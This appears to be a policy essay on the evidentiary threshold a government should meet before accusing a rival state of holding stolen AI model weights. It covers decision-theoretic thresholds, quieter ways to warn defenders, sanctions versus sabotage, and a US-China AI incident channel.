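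The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gave the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both companies below level 3.

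Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact level. But Faisal notes that in an August risk report Anthropic described state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards and said that no leading developer was secure enough against them.

These ratings make it more plausible that a capable state could steal the weights if it tried, but they are not evidence that one has tried or succeeded. In the SolarWinds case, most customers exposed to the back door suffered no deeper intrusion that investigators know of.

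A company's security level gives only limited help in identifying who stole its weights. If a company really is at level 3, it should be able to keep out most criminals, so a successful theft would be some evidence of a state's involvement, but not of Norland's in particular, because several states could have done it. A criminal gang might also steal the weights of a company just below level 3, and Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI without government backing.

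Poor monitoring can also lead investigators to conclude wrongly that no theft took place. A log with no record of copying is good evidence that nobody copied the weights if the company records every use of them, but very weak evidence if it keeps few records or the intruders could have erased them.

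## What standard an announcement about stolen weights should meet

If investigators conclude that Norland probably holds a stolen model, the victim's government still has to decide whether to announce it. No government appears to have made such a claim about a rival state as of 5 December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest official claim since then seems to be the US advisory of September 2026, which concerned distillation, according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026).

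No one seems to have published a standard for announcing that a state holds stolen weights. It has to be based on general arguments about mistakes and their consequences, and for now any numbers in it are guesses.

### Weighing a false accusation against silence

The government can make two mistakes: it can accuse Norland falsely, or it can keep quiet about a real theft. Call the cost of a false accusation A, the cost of silence about a real theft B, and the probability that Norland holds the weights p. The expected cost of announcing is then (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of silence is p × B. Announcing is the better choice if

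(1 − p) × A < p × B

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B)

If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as silence (A = 9 and B = 1), the government should announce only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. If silence would do more harm, say B = 4, the threshold falls to 9/(9 + 4), or about 69 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so officials do not have to put a dollar value on either.

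The starting estimates in the earlier calculation gave a 41 per cent chance that Norland held a usable copy, which is too low for an announcement in either case. A government that announced at 41 per cent would be acting as if silence were at least 1.4 times as harmful as a false accusation. It might believe that, but it should be able to explain why.

A true accusation might also do harm, such as exposing an agent or provoking retaliation, which this simple version ignores. If that harm is C, the threshold becomes A / (A + B − C). With A = 9, B = 4 and C = 1, it rises from 69 to 75 per cent. If C is as large as B, the government should keep quiet even when it is certain.

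The rule also works only if the probabilities analysts give are accurate, and nobody knows how often past attributions were wrong. If claims that analysts call 90 per cent likely are true only 75 per cent of the time, a government that relies on such a claim to meet a 90 per cent threshold has not met it.

### What each mistake would cost

The evidence on how much public accusations damage relations is mixed. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that China suspended its participation in a joint cybersecurity working group after the United States charged five Chinese military hackers in May 2014. The two countries still reached two agreements that year on avoiding military crises. In September 2026, Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) suggested that the distillation advisory might complicate a planned meeting between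 the two presidents. China dismissed the advisory (AFP, *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*, 2026), but the meeting went ahead two weeks later.

Claiming that Norland has the weights would probably be more dangerous than either of those accusations, because it would imply that Norland's military might already be using the model. That would put pressure on the victim's government to act quickly.

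An accuser should also lose some credibility for a false claim, but only if somebody finds out that it was false. Norland could not prove that it doesn't have the weights, because even if it opened every data centre to inspectors, a copy could be on a disk in somebody's desk.

The accuser would therefore suffer only part of the harm from its own mistake, and Norland and other countries would suffer the rest. Suppose that A is 9, of which only 3 falls on the accuser, and that B is 4. A government that considered only the harm to itself would make the announcement once it was about 43 per cent sure (3/7), when it should wait until it was about 69 per cent sure (9/13). This is a good reason not to let the accusing government set the standard alone.

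The remaining harm is a faster race to build more powerful AI. Officials who believed that Norland had caught up might press their own developers to move faster and test less, and Norland might do the same. A true announcement could also have this effect, so C should include some of this harm.

But silence would leave people unprepared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of published weights, potentially without any of the safeguards. Thieves also lack a developer's legal and commercial reasons to use the model carefully. A power company unaware of the theft might not hurry to fix software flaws the stolen model could find. Allied governments and other AI developers might not look for the same intruders in their own networks.

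The harm from staying silent also depends on how far behind Norland was before the theft. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. If Norland was similarly far behind, its own models might match the stolen one after about seven months, and a warning would then be much less useful. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. The stolen model might stay valuable for longer if Norland used it to speed up its own research, but a government that wants to warn people cannot wait indefinitely for better evidence.

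*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a state steals model weights. Officials would have a detailed and largely classified policy, and the public would see a short, deliberately less specific version. Once a government had made such a threat, staying silent about a theft would do more harm, because Norland would know that it had stolen the weights and gone unpunished. A false accusation would also do more harm, because penalties would follow it. The classified policy would be a sensible place to set a threshold of evidence, before a crisis gives anyone a reason to lower it.

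### Quieter ways to warn

The government has options between a full announcement and complete silence, such as briefing the people at risk in secret. Network defenders mostly need to know what the stolen model can do and how the intruders got in, and they can act on that without a public statement about Norland.

Such briefings reduce the harm of staying silent and so raise the confidence a government needs before going public. If they removed three quarters of that harm, B would fall from 4 to 1 and the threshold would rise from 69 to 90 per cent. A government that was 80 per cent sure should then not make its accusation public, although it should have done so without the briefings.

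Officials cannot secretly brief every hospital and water company, and the more people they tell, the more likely a leak becomes. A leak could turn the briefing into an anonymous public accusation that no official has to defend, much as happened after the JPMorgan break-in.

A public warning that names no state, like CISA's November alert about Artex, would reach more defenders. A warning about stolen weights could say that somebody may be running a copy of a particular model and list the kinds of attack to expect. Readers would probably still suspect Norland, but the government would not have publicly accused it.

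A private protest does much less for defenders, but it lets Norland correct a mistake quietly. One essay in the collection by Levite and colleagues describes a similar practice at sea. A captain who meets a vessel behaving dangerously broadcasts its identity and position so that nearby ships can protect themselves. The captain's superiors then raise the matter privately with their counterparts before considering penalties such as closing ports to the offender. A government that followed this example would give defenders the technical details at once and wait for Norland to answer before accusing it publicly.

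The government could also publicly accuse Norland of the intrusion alone. On the earlier estimates, it was 86 per cent likely that Norland had broken in but only 41 per cent likely that it had a usable copy of the model. Officials could say that Norland's military intelligence broke into the company's network and that they do not yet know whether it obtained the model. Some reporters would leave out the second part, as coverage of the QTFY hackers shows. But the statement would be accurate, and officials could add to it later without retracting anything. This is probably the best public option when a government is much surer who broke in than whether they copied the model.

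### Three standards applied to one case

Suppose investigators have traffic records showing that the weights left the company's network, and malware that matches Grey Heron's. The government could publish both. It also has a report from an agent in Norland who has seen the model running there, but it cannot reveal that report. On the earlier estimates, the evidence it could publish makes the whole claim 65 per cent likely, and the agent's report raises this to 80 per cent.

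Three standards from the wider debate about attribution lead to different decisions. The percentages for the rising standard come from the decision rule, with B still at 4 and the harm from a mistake set at 4 if the government only made a statement, 9 if it imposed sanctions and 96 if it sabotaged Norland's data centres.

| Standard | Probability that counts | Level required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
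| High confidence, no evidence shown | 80 per cent | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Do not announce |
| Enough evidence for cross-checking | 65 per cent | More than 50 per cent | May announce |
| Certainty that rises with the response | 80 per cent | 50 per cent for a statement, 69 for sanctions, 96 for sabotage | May announce and impose sanctions, but not sabotage |

The best argument for requiring high confidence but not published evidence is that proof that a state has the stolen weights will often have to stay secret, like the agent's report in this case. If the government had to publish its evidence, it would have to choose between protecting its agent and warning the public.

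The argument against this standard is that nobody outside government could tell whether officials had met it. Officials who applied the 2018 US definition of high confidence would not make an announcement when they were only 80 per cent sure, because a one-in-five chance of error is a reasonable doubt. But they could claim high confidence without meeting that definition. The US government's claims before the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a precedent, because they too were about what a secretive state possessed, and inspectors never found the alleged weapons stockpiles.

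The cross-checking that Eichensehr proposes for cyber operations in general would address this problem. Outside analysts with access to the traffic records might notice that the supposed theft was an engineer's backup. They also have no stake in the accusation, which matters when the accuser suffers only part of the harm from a mistake.

But the minimum she suggests is only slightly better than even odds. In this case, readers with only the published evidence would still see a 35 per cent chance that the claim was wrong. They would also have to trust that the company had not altered its records.

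Some lawyers favour a sliding scale, in which the standard of evidence rises with the severity of the planned response. This has the advantage of requiring the most certainty where a mistake would do the most harm. A government could make a statement fairly early, but would have to meet the strictest test before responding with sabotage.

A government that makes an accusation may not control the response to it. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours of Michael Kratsios's post about Kimi K3. Legislators, allies or a later president could also act on an accusation that the government meant only as a rebuke. The required certainty should therefore depend on the most serious response that the accusation is likely to support. An accusation of possessing stolen weights could support a very serious one.

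A government could combine parts of these standards. It could set a high threshold for its own judgement, with the worst likely response in mind, and publish what it can. Evidence that the weights left the network would be the most useful to publish, because that was the weakest part of the original case. If publishing the company's records would help other intruders, an independent laboratory could examine them instead.

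In the worked case, a government with a 90 per cent threshold would not claim that Norland has the weights. It could still brief defenders and accuse Norland of the break-in.

### What an accusation could justify

A claim that a state possesses stolen weights would be most dangerous if used to justify sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage a rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, and that fear of this could deter such bids. The paper calls this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade a model's training to physical strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends clearly communicated steps of escalation, more transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities.

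Their argument does not obviously cover stolen weights. They worry about a state that pulls far ahead, but a state that steals its rival's best model has at most caught up. Sabotage also works less well against a copy. An attack on Norland's data centres might stop it from running the model for a while, but Norland could keep the weights on disks elsewhere. Officials could still stretch the argument by claiming that Norland would use the stolen model to build something better.

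*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar situation in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It compares this with past operations against nuclear programmes, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and notes that stability would require each side to see enough of what its rivals are doing. A false claim that Norland had the stolen model would mean this condition had not been met, and the government would be attacking Norland over a model that Norland did not have. Hendrycks and his co-authors list monitoring rival projects and defining the thresholds for escalation among the problems that have no tidy technical solution.

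Another objection is that the arrangement works only if the states involved already accept it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that, as with nuclear deterrence, there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". Norland's leaders might see sabotage as the start of a war, especially if they knew they had stolen nothing. Ruling out sabotage would remove one way for a mistaken attribution to become a military conflict. It would not make the situation safe, because an unrestrained race to build powerful AI also raises the risk of escalation, as the same paper concedes.

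Sanctions are a less drastic response and require less proof. Just Security proposes imposing them in phases on Chinese companies accused of distillation. The United States would begin by adding the companies to the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens American interests. It would then restrict their use of American cloud computing and sanction individuals. If the companies still did not stop, it would cut them off from the American financial system. Each phase would require a record of evidence and set conditions for lifting the penalties. The proposal acknowledges that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

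A government could adapt most of this plan to a theft of weights, and it could impose the penalties for the intrusion without claiming that Norland had a usable copy. The conditions for lifting the penalties would be harder to write. American developers might be able to see that a company has stopped sending fraudulent requests, but Norland could not show that it had deleted every copy of the weights. The penalties would therefore be either permanent or tied to something else, such as an end to intrusions.

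A claim that a state has stolen weights could also be used to argue for looser safety rules. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has cited the need to outpace China as a reason to regulate advanced AI only lightly. An announcement that China had the best American model would make that argument sound more urgent. It might also weaken support for slowing down, which Anthropic and the heads of other AI companies had backed by September.

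The same announcement is at least as good an argument for not speeding up development. If a rival can steal each new model, building the next one faster only gives the rival a better model sooner. Improving security first would be a more direct response, and officials could defend it even if they were only 41 per cent sure that the weights had been stolen.

### Raising it through the US-China channel first

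In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which might let one government raise a suspected theft with the other before announcing it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the discussion. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

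Neither announcement explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. On 18 November, Al-Sayed still described the channel as something the two presidents might discuss setting up.

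A possession claim would not fit the channel easily, because it accuses the government that receives it, whereas Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. The theft of an American model would still be such an incident, so Washington could report that certain files left a company's network on certain dates and that a copy may be in China, without saying who took them. It could also pass on any dangerous behaviour that the developer had found in the model, since neither country would benefit if the thieves lost control of it.

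In her comparison with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, Al-Sayed also points out that private companies hold most of the information about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the centers in 1987 so that each could notify the other about its own weapons, which it understood and controlled. Some recent hacking incidents, by contrast, became public only because companies reported them. The American government could not send a prompt alert about a theft that the victim had not noticed or had not reported.

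China also has a poor record of answering calls in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Freeman and McFarland think that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make the United States more willing to take risks. China was more receptive in 2020, when it feared an American attack and General Mark Milley called to say that none was coming. If that pattern holds, China might ignore a complaint about stolen weights but welcome a message that ruled out sabotage.

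A government that suspects a theft of weights can usually wait a few days for a reply, so a slow answer would matter less here than in the emergencies that hotlines are mainly for. Experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) worry about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. Lawfare makes a similar case from the Cuban missile crisis, when Soviet diplomats in Washington had to hand their messages to a telegraph runner. For a suspected theft, written messages might work best. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based hotline on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally answering it.

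The thieves will learn from even a careful message that somebody has noticed them. Investigators should therefore secure their evidence first, and the sender should base the message on the company's own records, not on anything an agent reported.

China left the cybersecurity working group in 2014 after an American accusation, and it might also abandon the new channel if one of the first messages accused it of theft. The two governments would then be without it if an AI system did something that looked like an attack. Washington could avoid this by protesting through its ambassador, or through the cybercrime hotline the two countries set up in 2016, and keeping the new channel for emergencies.
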